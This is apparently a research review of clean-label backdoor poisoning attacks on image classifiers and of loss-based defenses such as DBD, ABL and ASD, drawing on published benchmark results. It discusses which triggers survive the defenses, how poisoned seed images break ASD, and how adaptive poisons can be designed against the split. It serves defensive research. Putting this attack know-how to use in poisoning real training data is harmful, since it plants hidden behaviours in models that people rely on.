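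A four-corner trigger would be a fairer test, but it might not change the result. Under the same assumptions about SimCLR's crops, about 18% of views would contain at least one complete pattern. Both views of an image would contain one about 3% of the time, which is six times as often as with one corner but still rare.

A trigger that covers the whole image would be harder to remove. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) tested rotation, resized crops and flips during ordinary training. These alterations damaged triggers in a fixed position but did less harm to triggers spread over the whole image, and sometimes strengthened them.

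Huang and colleagues varied the position and size of the trigger only for BadNets. They tried all four corners and the centre, and squares from one to four pixels wide, and the ASR under DBD never exceeded 1.41%. A square crop with half the image's area always contains the central trigger, so cropping can't be the only reason DBD stopped that version of the attack.

However, the result doesn't carry over to clean-label poisons, because BadNets puts the square on images of many classes, whereas a label-consistent attacker puts it only on images of cats. Repeating the label-consistent attack with a central square would be a simple way to test how much of DBD's success depends on cropping.

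### Removing labels or altering images?

Strong alterations can stop this attack even when the defender keeps every label. Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the poisoned data with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion. The label-consistent attack's ASR fell to 1.1%, and clean accuracy was 96.1%, higher than without a defense. The ASR of BadNets, which used the same square, stayed at 99.9%.

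CutMix must do more than cover the trigger square, since that would have stopped BadNets too. The label-consistent attack is probably easier to disrupt because its images still contain part of a cat, so the network can learn their label with less reliance on the trigger.

This makes it harder to explain DBD's success. When Huang and colleagues replaced the label-free encoder with one trained in the standard way, they restored the labels and returned to much milder alterations. Either change, or both together, could account for the difference between 98.50% and 5.87%. Training an encoder with both labels and SimCLR's alterations would separate the two effects.

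### Other target classes and gentler perturbations

Huang et al. and Gao et al. both used "cat" as the target class on CIFAR-10. Gao et al. tested their own defense, ASD, with five target classes, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 1.4%. They didn't test DBD across those classes, and this gap matters more because DBD failed in a test with aeroplanes.

The tests also cover only one way of making the images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues' GAN method moves each poison towards a class the attacker picks, so the explanation about untargeted perturbations doesn't apply to it directly. The poisons might still scatter if the attacker picked a different class for each one.

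The tests used fairly strong adversarial perturbations. A change of 16 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 887, nearly three times the limit of 300 in Turner and colleagues' main experiments. Such large changes may have made the poisons easy for DBD to reject. A limit of 8 out of 255, which worked well against FixMatch in Connor and Emanuele's tests, would test the defense harder than raising the limit above 32.

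## Which evaluations find weaker protection?

The clearest failure involves SIG, which adds a faint wave to correctly labelled images. SIG is three years older than DBD, so nobody designed it to defeat label-free training. In one large benchmark, DBD often left SIG nearly as strong as before and sometimes made it stronger. A smaller test found the opposite. DBD has also failed against several dirty-label attacks, so its failure against SIG doesn't by itself show that correct labels are the cause.

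The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks against nine defenses, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five types of network. Two of the attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack, are clean-label. The target is always the first class in the dataset, which is "aeroplane" for CIFAR-10.

### SIG on CIFAR-10

BackdoorBench's version of SIG changes pixel values by up to 40 out of 255, twice as much as Barni and colleagues used on traffic signs. The table compares it with Blended, a dirty-label attack that also covers the whole image. The figures are from the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* and are for PreAct-ResNet18, which is closely related to the network in the original DBD tests.

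| Share of training set poisoned | SIG, no defense | SIG, DBD | Blended, no defense | Blended, DBD | Clean accuracy, DBD against SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41.27% | 0.07% | 56.11% | 0.00% | 74.78% |
| 0.5% | 82.43% | 72.37% | 93.30% | 0.01% | 77.35% |
| 1% | 83.40% | 67.82% | 94.88% | 8.04% | 75.01% |
| 5% | 97.09% | 95.58% | 99.61% | 99.99% | 74.86% |
| 10% | 98.27% | 100% | 99.92% | 99.98% | 60.67% |

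The rows for 0.5% and 1% matter most. At 0.5%, each attack uses 250 poisoned images, and Blended is stronger than SIG without a defense. DBD reduces Blended to one success in 9,000 but lowers SIG's attack success rate (ASR) by only ten points. No other attack in the benchmark exceeded an ASR of 7.00% under DBD at this rate, or 14.36% at 1%. At 0.5%, a few of these attacks were weak even without a defense (WaNet had an ASR of 1.12%), but DBD cut LF's ASR from 75.09% to 3.63%.

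At higher poisoning rates SIG no longer stands out, because Blended also succeeds at 5%. At 10%, so do LF and SSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a text string in each image. But a 10% rate is an unrealistic test of a clean-label attack, since it means poisoning every aeroplane in the training set. Clean accuracy without a defense was 84.48% at that rate, about nine points lower than at the others.

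SIG is hard for most defenses to stop, including those that keep every label. At a 5% poisoning rate, six of the other eight defenses left its attack success rate above 93%. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, reduced the rate to 0.21% and kept clean accuracy at 86.64%. However, it needs some clean images. Anti-backdoor learning reduced the attack success rate to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 46.14%.

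The benchmark's other clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack, did much worse. With 500 poisoned aeroplanes, DBD reduced its success rate from 90.63% to 6.47%, even though the listed limit on pixel changes was only 8 out of 255. So a small perturbation and an easily recognised target class are not enough for this attack to succeed against DBD. However, there is some doubt about which attack was tested, because the supplement's description fits Hidden Trigger better, while the settings it lists are for an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

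### Networks on which DBD made SIG stronger

Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on other networks. The last column gives the highest ASR among the other seven attacks under DBD in the same setting.

| Network | Share poisoned | SIG, no defense | SIG, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD | Strongest other attack, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.5% | 61.20% | 95.23% | 86.69% | 74.11% | 10.99% |
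| DenseNet-161 | 1% | 82.66% | 96.00% | 86.63% | 63.01% | 8.63% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.5% | 67.39% | 89.31% | 84.34% | 58.58% | 83.33% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 1% | 80.79% | 96.63% | 84.48% | 57.16% | 46.93% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.5% | 4.07% | 58.19% | 53.69% | 55.05% | 16.97% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1% | 3.87% | 92.52% | 63.63% | 57.50% | 22.30% |

SIG succeeded more often against DBD than against ordinary training in all six cases. On EfficientNet-B3 at a 1% poisoning rate, ordinary training produced no visible backdoor, while DBD produced one that worked on 92.52% of images.

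As in Connor and Emanuele's experiments, removing labels may help the attacker when a model is slow to learn the classes. These networks were not very accurate even without a defense.

VGG-19 has to be left out. The supplement lists a clean accuracy of 10.00% for DBD on that network and an ASR of either 0% or 100%, which means the model gave every image the same label. An average over all five networks would count the models with an ASR of 0% as perfect defenses. Wu and colleagues attribute the instability to the lack of batch normalisation, a standard component that keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale.

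### How the wave may get through

SIG's wave should survive SimCLR's alterations better than most triggers. It repeats across the image, so every crop of reasonable size contains it and both views of a photograph show much the same pattern, whereas two crops of a Blended image may show different parts of the Hello Kitty picture. The wave's vertical bands also stay vertical when the image is mirrored and remain visible when the colour is removed.

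Blurring weakens the wave without removing it. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the height of a wave of period $P$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

BackdoorBench's wave has six cycles across 32 columns, so its period $P$ is about 5.3 pixels, and a one-pixel blur halves its amplitude. If SimCLR first crops a quarter of the image's area and enlarges it to full size, the period doubles and the same blur removes only about 16% of the amplitude. Yang and colleagues' chequered pattern changes at every pixel, so a one-pixel blur would remove almost all of it.

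The benchmark also gives some indirect evidence that the wave affects the features. Besides ASR, it measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. With 50 poisoned aeroplanes, DBD's model had 74.78% clean accuracy but 21.54% robust accuracy with the wave added. The ASR was 0.07%, so nearly all the mistakes went to classes other than "aeroplane". For Blended at the same poisoning rate, robust accuracy was 81.22%.

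The wave therefore affected how the network processed the images, but 50 examples were too few to link that effect to the target class. With 250 examples, the link was strong. One possible explanation is that the encoder represents the wave and the final layer needs enough labelled examples to use it. A simpler possibility is that a strong wave makes images hard to classify. Testing the frozen encoder alone could distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

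DBD's loss may also help SIG more than Blended when the encoder is mediocre. Suppose the model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. With the same weights and constant as in the earlier examples, the pull on the "aeroplane" score is about 0.20 for a clean-label poison (an aeroplane with the wave) and 0.12 for a dirty-label one (a truck labelled "aeroplane"). If the model gives the true class only 0.75, the clean-label pull rises nearly tenfold, to 1.90, while the dirty-label pull rises only about threefold, to 0.37.

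This effect should occur in stage 2 of any DBD run. In Huang and colleagues' tests, stage 3 then raised accuracy to about 92%, but in BackdoorBench accuracy was still about 75% at the end of the run.

### A test in which DBD stopped SIG

*Training with More Confidence* also tested DBD against SIG on CIFAR-10 and got a very different result. DBD reduced the ASR from 99.08% to 1.51%, with a clean accuracy of 91.55%. It also kept the ASR below 2% for the other five attacks in that comparison.

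The authors' interests can't explain the disagreement. *Training with More Confidence* reports stronger protection from DBD even though it proposes a rival defense, while BackdoorBench reports weaker protection even though its first author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-authored DBD.

Training quality is a more likely explanation. At 5% poisoning, DBD's final model was about 17 points more accurate in *Training with More Confidence* than in BackdoorBench. BackdoorBench used the original lengths for the first two stages, 100 passes for the encoder and ten for the final layer. Its general setting of 100 passes may have applied to stage 3, which lasted 190 passes in the original, but the shorter training alone seems unlikely to have lowered accuracy so much.

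Other figures in the benchmark suggest that something went wrong in training. In the BadNets tests, DBD's clean accuracy was 71.59% with 50 poisoned images and 89.65% with 5,000, although adding poison shouldn't make a model more accurate. Wu and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper where they could and did not tune them for each test, arguing that a real defender couldn't either. The main tables come from a single random seed, and the experiments they repeated with five seeds didn't include DBD.

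Poor training can't be the whole explanation, because the same weak version of DBD stopped every other attack on PreAct-ResNet18 at 0.5% and 1%. DBD may have to be well trained to stop SIG, even though a badly trained version can stop dirty-label attacks. If so, low clean accuracy would also be a sign of weaker protection against clean-label poisons, which would give defenders another reason to monitor it.

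The strength of the wave could also matter, since an encoder can pick up a trigger that changes pixels by 40 more easily than one that changes them by 20. BackdoorBench also used a stronger version of Blended, with the Hello Kitty picture at 20% opacity instead of Gao and colleagues' 10%. At 5% poisoning, Blended's ASR under DBD was 99.99% in BackdoorBench and 0.7% in Gao and colleagues' test. Testing SIG at several strengths against a DBD model with at least 90% clean accuracy would resolve much of the uncertainty.

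Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later expanded the benchmark to 12 attacks, 16 defenses and 11,492 evaluations, but this edition adds little on this point because it shows DBD's results in charts rather than exact figures. They observe that DBD usually gets worse as the poisoning rate rises, which they attribute to the sorting step missing more poisons. SIG fits this pattern only partly, since 250 poisons were already enough for an ASR of 72.37%.

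### Dirty-label attacks that also get through

Gao and colleagues' tests provide a control. Their version of DBD was about as accurate as the original, but it failed completely against some dirty-label attacks. The table shows its ASR against two of them, with 5% of the training set poisoned. Without a defense, both attacks had an ASR above 98% on every dataset.

| Dataset | Blended, DBD | IAB, DBD |
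|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 100% | 0% |
| VGGFace2, 30 classes | 0.7% | 2.5% |

A trigger can therefore survive all three stages even when the labels are false. If DBD is tested against a clean-label attack and the ASR is high, DBD may be unable to handle that trigger whether or not the labels are correct. To show that correct labels matter, a test would have to put the same trigger on the same number of images, once on target-class images and once on relabelled images from other classes. BackdoorBench's comparison of SIG with Blended comes close, but the two attacks use different triggers.

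Gao and colleagues blame stage 2, where the final layer trains on all the labels, including false ones. But DBD also runs this stage against BadNets and WaNet, and it stopped both on CIFAR-10. The final layer can only use the encoder's output, so the explanation works only if the encoder already represents the triggers of the attacks that succeeded.

The pattern across datasets is hard to predict. Blended used the same kind of random-noise trigger on ImageNet and VGGFace2 but succeeded completely on one and failed on the other. The number of poisoned images may have mattered, because a 5% poisoning rate is about 1,940 images in the ImageNet subset and 450 in the VGGFace2 subset. The networks also differed.

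The two groups also disagree about IAB. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned, Gao and colleagues found that DBD left the attack's success rate at 100%, while BackdoorBench found that DBD reduced it from 90.20% to 6.12% on PreAct-ResNet18. BackdoorBench's version of DBD is the less accurate one, but it protects better here. So BackdoorBench doesn't always report weaker protection, and a version of DBD with low accuracy can still block some triggers.

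#### A possible false success

Gao and colleagues tested Refool, which makes the trigger look like a reflection in glass, and DBD held it to 0.5% or less on all four datasets. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench classifies Refool as an attack that leaves labels correct, so this result could be mistaken for a success against a second clean-label attack.

This is impossible for at least two of the datasets. The ImageNet subset has 38,859 images in 30 classes, or about 1,300 per class, and the VGGFace2 subset averages 300 per class. Poisoning 5% of either set takes about one and a half times as many images as an average class contains. Some of the poisons must therefore have come from other classes and had false labels, and Gao and colleagues treat the label-consistent attack as their only clean-label one. Their own defense, ASD, held the success rates of IAB and Blended to 1.6% or less on all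 four datasets, but its main tests also include no clean-label attack other than the label-consistent one.

### Newer attacks and the need for a baseline

The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench, the tests by Gao and colleagues, and the tests in *Training with More Confidence* do not include Narcissus, Hidden Trigger or Sleeper Agent, so they do not test the survival argument's predictions for these attacks. Zeng and colleagues themselves say it is critical to research how to remove the effects of Narcissus without harming accuracy.

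A test of Narcissus would need a careful baseline, because published results on CIFAR-10 without a defense range from under 1% to over 97%. Nguyen and colleagues averaged 56.16% over three runs of the original attack on a ResNet-18. Choosing the images that were hardest to classify raised this to 89.65%, and choosing the easiest lowered it to 13.06%.

Suppose that DBD left Narcissus with a 10% success rate. That would be strong protection against the version with hard images, but almost no protection against the version with easy images. If the undefended attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, a 10% success rate would mean that DBD had made things worse, as it did with SIG on EfficientNet-B3.

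The same caution applies to the lowest poisoning rates in BackdoorBench. With 50 poisoned images, BadNets had an ASR of 1.23% without a defense and 4.90% with DBD. The attack had not created a backdoor for DBD to stop, and the increase is about what one would expect from a less accurate classifier. DBD's success against SIG at that rate is more meaningful, since the ASR fell from 41.27% to 0.07%.

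Running DBD against hard, random and easy images would also show whether the gain from hard images outweighs the risk that DBD distrusts them.

### Can an encoder learn the link by itself?

Research on attacking self-supervised encoders tests only whether an encoder can tie a trigger to a class without seeing labels. CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, shows that it can, at least when only target-class images carry the trigger. The trigger covers the whole image, so cropping doesn't remove it. CTRL is direct evidence against the strongest claim about DBD's first stage, that training without labels prevents any link between trigger and class from forming.

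The differences between CTRL's setting and DBD's could help either the attacker or the defender. In CTRL's setting, someone trains a classifier on the attacked encoder, and no later stage sorts the images or retrains the encoder. DBD does both, which could weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. But DBD's final layer trains on the poisoned images with the target label, so the attacker only needs the encoder to represent the trigger clearly. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench includes code for both CTRL and DBD, so other researchers could test the combination fairly easily.

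Two attacks from 2025 extend this work but are further from DBD's setting. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports that faint triggers made for ordinary training often fail on self-supervised encoders because they resemble the changes made by augmentation. Its attack, INACTIVE, optimises a trigger to differ from those changes. However, the attacker tampers with the encoder and passes it on, whereas a DBD defender trains the encoder from scratch, so the attack is relevant mainly to defenders who download an encoder to save time.

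Noisy Alignment, from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), works by poisoning data. It arranges the contents of each poisoned image so that random cropping produces the pairs of views the attacker wants. The random cropping that DBD relies on to destroy triggers therefore becomes part of the attack. But someone checking the labels might notice these images, because they are not ordinary photographs of the target class with a trigger added. The attack shows that random cropping can help an attacker who plans for it, but not that it would help a normal clean-label poison.

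## How does loss-based splitting treat a correctly labelled poison?

If a trigger survives label-free training, a defense can still stop the attack by treating the poisons' labels as untrustworthy. Loss-based splitting uses each image's loss to decide which labels to trust, and three well-known methods apply different rules. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) flags the images whose loss falls fastest in ordinary training as suspect. DBD selects the images with the lowest loss after label-free training as trusted. ASD starts with DBD's rule, then selects the images whose loss drops least when a copy of the model trains on all the labels for one pass.

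ABL takes a low loss as evidence that an image is poisoned, while DBD takes it as evidence that the image is clean. Both rules can correctly identify a truck that carries the trigger and is labelled "bird". An ordinary network soon learns to classify the image by its trigger, so the loss falls quickly. A network with a label-free encoder still represents it as a truck, so the loss stays high. But a clear photograph of a bird that carries the trigger and is labelled "bird" can have a low loss in both networks simply because it shows a bird.

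### ABL suspects what the model learns fastest

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. For all nine, the average loss fell faster on the poisons than on clean images during the first few training passes. The poison loss was close to zero after two passes for six of the attacks, but took longer to fall that far for SIG, feature collision and LBA.

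Removing low-loss images at that point doesn't work well, because some poisons still have a high loss and many clean images soon have a low one. ABL widens the gap with a modified loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy for one image and $\gamma$ is a threshold, normally 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the label. Training lowers the loss as usual when it is above $\gamma$, but the sign changes below $\gamma$ and training raises the loss again. This keeps the loss on most images near the threshold, but the loss on an easily learned poison falls too fast to be held there. ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the model to raise its loss on them while it learns from the rest.

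At that rate, SIG and the label-consistent attack poison every image in the target class, so their loss curves come from models trained without any unaltered images of that class.

In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested ABL against the label-consistent attack. None of the 500 images ABL isolated was a poison when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when it was 10%.

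At 5%, half the target class was poisoned, and a random 500 training images would have included about 25 poisons. ABL isolated none, which suggests that the poisons had a higher loss than many clean images. This makes sense for an attack that makes images hard to classify, as long as the model can still learn the class from the unaltered half. ABL then unlearned 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place. At 10%, every image with the target label was a poison, so the perfect score shows that the model learned this class fastest, but not that ABL could tell a poisoned image from a clean one of the same class.

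Wu and colleagues also found that the loss on poisons generally falls more slowly when the trigger is weaker or there are fewer poisons. With BadNets, the loss on poisons sometimes stayed above the loss on clean images, possibly because cropping removed the small trigger during training. Li and colleagues had trained without cropping and similar alterations because these weaken backdoors.

Gao and colleagues got a much better result from ABL. With a quarter of the cat class poisoned, it reduced the label-consistent attack's ASR from 99.9% to 1.3%, although clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. They tried six values of $\gamma$ for each attack and reported the best result, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell which value was best. On the face dataset VGGFace2, tuned ABL reduced this attack's ASR to 0% but left the ASRs of the five other attacks between 19.6% and 96.7%.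 Correct labels alone therefore don't make a poison hard for ABL to defend against.

### How many poisons does DBD trust?

In the test with 1,250 poisoned cat images, Huang and colleagues found only 13 poisons among the 25,000 images whose labels DBD kept. A random half of the training set would have contained about 625.

This result is close to those for dirty-label attacks, where between 6 and 38 of 2,500 poisons entered the pool. Detection looks excellent by this measure, but poisoned and clean images were only weakly separated when Huang and colleagues ranked the images within the target class. The table converts their percentages into counts.

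| Images labelled "cat" with the highest loss | Poisons among them | Share | Poisons expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 163 | 43.47% | 94 |
| 750 | 278 | 37.07% | 188 |
| 1,500 | 517 | 34.47% | 375 |
| 2,250 | 732 | 32.53% | 563 |

Poisons made up 25% of the cat class and a larger share of the high-loss cats, but clean cats still outnumbered them in every row. With BadNets, all of the first 375 images were poisons.

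The two results are consistent if DBD left most of the cat class, including clean cats, out of the trusted pool. The table accounts for 732 poisons, so the other 518 were among the 2,750 cats with the lowest loss. Only 13 of these 518 poisons entered the pool. The other 505 missed the cut-off for the whole dataset even though they had a lower loss than 2,250 other cats, and many of the clean cats ranked among them must have missed it too.

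Poisons made up 29% of the last 750 cats that the table covers. If their share was no higher among the cats between that point and the cut-off, at least 1,760 cats lay there. That leaves at most about 990 cats in the trusted pool, compared with 2,500 for an average class. This is a rough inference from Huang and colleagues' figures, and it assumes that both sets of counts come from the same training run.

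Cats are among the harder CIFAR-10 classes to recognise, so a high loss across the class would not be surprising. The poisons may have raised the loss further, because a quarter of the images labelled "cat" no longer looked like cats to a network.

Counting the clean cats in the trusted pool would show whether DBD separates poisoned cats from clean ones or leaves out both at about the same rate. If the pool held about 950 clean cats, it would contain roughly a quarter of them and 1% of the poisoned ones, which is strong separation. If it held only 50, it would contain about 1% of each, and the low poison count would reflect the choice of target class. Running the first two stages on unpoisoned data would show how many cats DBD leaves out anyway, and repeating the attack on an easier class, such as cars, would show whether more poisons enter the pool.

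Even weak separation was better than the alternatives in the same comparison. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups of feature vectors, discarded about 10,000 images but none of the 1,250 poisons. Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers among the features, removed 33 poisons when it discarded 750 images from each class. The backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time after either method.

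The count of 13 also describes only the first split, and later splits may readmit more poisons. Even 13 is not a safe number for every trigger, since Yang and colleagues' chequered pattern worked in ordinary training with a single poison.

### ASD adds a test of how fast the loss drops

DBD's rule removes the labels of hard clean images along with those of poisons. Gao and colleagues designed ASD to recover the hard images. It trains with MixMatch throughout, using labels only for a trusted pool that it rebuilds in three stages. On CIFAR-10, the stages work like this:

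1. For 60 passes, ASD starts from ten clean seed images per class. Every five passes it enlarges the pool by ten images per class, choosing those with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy within each class.
2. For the next 30 passes, it trusts the 25,000 images with the lowest loss in the whole dataset, regardless of class.
3. For the last 30 passes, it trusts the 25,000 images whose loss drops least in a short trial of ordinary training.

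For the trial, ASD copies the current model and trains part of the copy for one pass on every image with its given label. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\beta$ for the learning rate, each training step changes the copy's weights by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \theta' - \beta \nabla_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\theta'}(x), y\big), \qquad \text{starting from } \theta' = \theta$$

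ASD then computes the drop in loss for each image,

$$\Delta(x,y) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SCE}}\big(f_{\theta}(x), y\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SCE}}\big(f_{\theta'}(x), y\big)$$

where CE is plain cross-entropy and SCE is symmetric cross-entropy. It trusts the images with the smallest $\Delta$ and discards the copy, so any backdoor the copy has learned never reaches the real model.

The rule assumes that one pass is enough to learn a trigger but not an unusual photograph. If a strangely posed cat and a truck labelled "cat" both start with a loss of 5, the trial might reduce the cat's loss to 4.5 and the truck's to 0.5. ASD would then treat the cat as clean, but not the truck. The trial has to be short because a copy trained for several passes also learns the difficult clean images.

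ASD's accuracy was only about 80% without this stage. Gao and colleagues also sped up DBD by putting the new rule into its final stage after ten passes, which cut that stage from 190 passes to 25.

#### Results on the label-consistent attack

ASD reduced the attack's ASR to 0.9% on CIFAR-10, 0.2% on VGGFace2, and zero on traffic signs and the ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.1%, compared with 90.6% for DBD. Adding more poison didn't raise the ASR. With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, it was 3.1% with 300 poisoned cats, 0.9% with 1,250 and zero with 2,500. These small differences may be random variation between runs, since five runs of the standard test had a mean of 2.2% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

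On another network, VGG-11, ASD reduced the ASR from 99.9% to 3.1%. The tests on MobileNet and DenseNet-121 are weaker evidence for ASD, because the attack's ASR was only 7.2% and 2.3% without a defense.

ASD's last rule is also well suited to the label-consistent attack. The attack's poisons have lost much of their natural content, so a model that hasn't learned the trigger gives them a high loss. That loss drops sharply once the copy learns to use the trigger during the trial. SIG would be a harder test because it leaves the content intact.

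### Filling the pool class by class

ASD fills its pool class by class in stage 1 and from the whole dataset in stage 2. When Gao and colleagues selected from the whole dataset in stage 1 as well, accuracy collapsed because the small pool filled up with the easiest classes to learn. Selecting class by class in stage 2 let more poisons into the pool, and BadNets defeated the defense at a 20% poisoning rate.

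Selecting the lowest-loss images class by class fills the target class's quota even when losses in that class are high, whereas selecting them across the whole dataset can take few images from that class and more from others.

Huang and colleagues' counts show how large the difference could be for a clean-label attack. DBD kept the labels of 13 poisons when it selected the best half of the whole dataset. If it had selected the best half of each class instead, it would have kept the labels of 2,500 cats, at least 268 of them poisons. The number would be about 450 if 29% of the cats just above that cut-off were poisons.

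The advantage probably depends on the target class. If the attacker chose a class that the model learns easily, a dataset-wide rule might put well over half of that class in the trusted pool, including any poisons that still look like their class. A class-by-class quota would then be stricter. Gao and colleagues tested ASD with five target classes but didn't compare the two ways of filling the pool for easy and hard classes.

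### Poisoned seeds

ASD needs seed images with trustworthy labels before it can sort images by loss. Gao and colleagues tested ASD with poisons among the 100 seeds.

| Poisoned seeds | Label-consistent | Blended | BadNets | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

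The defense tolerated three poisoned seeds, but with four the label-consistent attack succeeded almost every time. Clean accuracy was still 93.2%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. A label-consistent poison always belongs to the target class, so four poisoned seeds would be four of the ten cat images from which the model first learns the class. The model then probably links the trigger to "cat", so other poisons get a low loss and enter the pool.

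The defense failed against Blended at the same point, so the weakness isn't specific to clean-label attacks. But a person choosing seeds would notice a truck labelled "cat" and might well accept a cat with a faint trigger. If the attacker has poisoned a quarter of the class and the defender picks ten cats at random, at least four will be poisons about 22% of the time. The chance falls to about 0.2% if the attacker has poisoned 300 cats, or 6% of the class.

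The defender can avoid the problem by taking seeds from elsewhere. When ASD started with 100 clean ImageNet images, the label-consistent attack succeeded 2.8% of the time and clean accuracy was 92.1%. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging the pool too quickly in stage 1 let in many poisons and could make the defense fail, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

### Unusual poisons and typical ones

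How the rules treat a clean-label poison should depend on how much the image still resembles its class. The table gives the expected outcome for four images labelled "bird", assuming the model hasn't yet learned the trigger when DBD or ASD sorts them.

| Image labelled "bird" | ABL | DBD | ASD, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual bird, no trigger | Not isolated | Loses its label | Keeps its label |
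| Truck with trigger | Isolated | Loses its label | Loses its label |
| Unusual or weakened bird with trigger | Isolated only if the model learns the trigger quickly | Loses its label | Loses its label if one pass teaches the trigger |
| Typical bird with trigger | Hard to tell from other typical birds | Keeps its label | Keeps its label |

An unusual bird image has natural features that predict its label poorly, which makes it useful to the attacker and also causes DBD to remove its label. Abbasi and colleagues describe a defense, Deep k-NN, that looks directly for mismatches between features and labels by examining each image's nearest neighbours.

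A typical bird with a trigger has a low loss before the model learns anything about the trigger, so DBD treats it as clean. ASD's last rule doesn't help, because a loss already close to zero can't drop far. If the loss goes from 0.3 to 0.2 during the trial, the image looks safer than the strangely posed cat, whose loss dropped by 0.5. A sorting rule based on loss can't distinguish this poison from a clean bird unless the trigger changes the loss.

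Keeping its label doesn't guarantee a successful attack, however, because a typical bird gives the model little reason to learn the trigger.

No one has published a test of how DBD sorts hard-sample poisons, but Nguyen and colleagues tested them against ABL. With the BadNets trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the ASR under ABL was 16.57% for random images and 68.00% for selected ones. The selected images also made a stronger attack without a defense, so their higher ASR under ABL doesn't alone show that they evade it. If the ABL test used one of the three poisoning rates in the paper's main tests, the selected images kept at least 69% of their undefended ASR and the random ones at most 54%.

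This fits the expectation that unusual images are slow to reach a low loss and so escape isolation, but the results for the Blended trigger don't. Under ABL, its ASR rose only from 28.79% with random images to 35.49% with the images Nguyen and colleagues selected. At each of the three rates, this would mean that the selected images lost a larger share of their undefended ASR than the random ones.

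Their results for spectral signatures are just as mixed. The method discarded about half of all clean images in every test, so discarding as many images at random would have caught about half of the poisons. With BadNets, it caught 32.8% of poisons on random images and 58.0% on selected ones. With Blended, the figure fell from 75.6% to 53.2%, and with SIG it rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. The trigger evidently affects the features too, so an image's difficulty before poisoning doesn't determine how a defense will rank it afterwards.

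### Newer ways to split

HARVEY, the 2025 defense by Zhao and Wressnegger, starts from the opposite assumption to DBD. It briefly trains an ordinary model on the poisoned data, ranks the images by the reversed term of symmetric cross-entropy and treats the lower half as suspicious. It then refines this set over several rounds while training a model to have as strong a backdoor as possible, and uses that model to recognise poisons.

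This starting point helps against clean-label attacks because a typical bird image with a trigger has a low loss. HARVEY should initially flag it as suspicious, whereas DBD would treat it as clean. But the suspicious half also contains thousands of clean images that are easy to classify. Later rounds can separate the poisoned birds from the clean ones only if the deliberately backdoored model learns to rely on the trigger rather than the birds. That is easiest when the trigger is strong, and much less certain when it is faint and the model can already classify the images.

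The defense in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) first trains an ordinary model on the poisoned data, then splits the images with help from CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and their captions. After the ordinary training, the defense takes less than three minutes on CIFAR-10. CLIP can help detect a truck labelled "bird", but a clear photograph of a bird would presumably match its label. Evidence against correctly labelled poisons would therefore have to come from the first model, which has learned the backdoor.

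The evaluation covers three clean-label attacks (the label-consistent attack, SIG and CTRL), a wider selection than in the original tests of DBD or ASD. It uses a poisoning rate of 50% for all three, which must refer to the target class. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, the same number as in the BackdoorBench test where ABL isolated no poisons. A splitting method that handles 2,500 poisons could still miss a much smaller set, such as the 20 images that the chequered pattern needs, because the trigger would have less effect on the average loss and a defender would have fewer examples from which to recognise it.

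## Can an attacker design poisons against the split?

An attacker who knows how a defense sorts images can try to make poisons that the defense will sort as clean. Huang and colleagues tried one such adaptive attack on DBD, and Gao and colleagues tried two on ASD. Each defense withstood the attacks designed for it, though one of the attacks designed for ASD, at its highest strength, broke DBD. The people who built the defenses also designed these tests, and they had little reason to keep searching for an attack that worked. Neither paper states whether the poisons kept their correct labels.

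### Clustering the poisons in DBD's encoder

DBD relies on its label-free encoder to scatter the poisons. Huang and colleagues therefore optimised a trigger to hold them together. For a trigger $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{t} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x \in X'} d\big(g(G(x;t)),\, \bar{g}'\big) \; - \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\bar{g}',\, \bar{g}_k\big)$$

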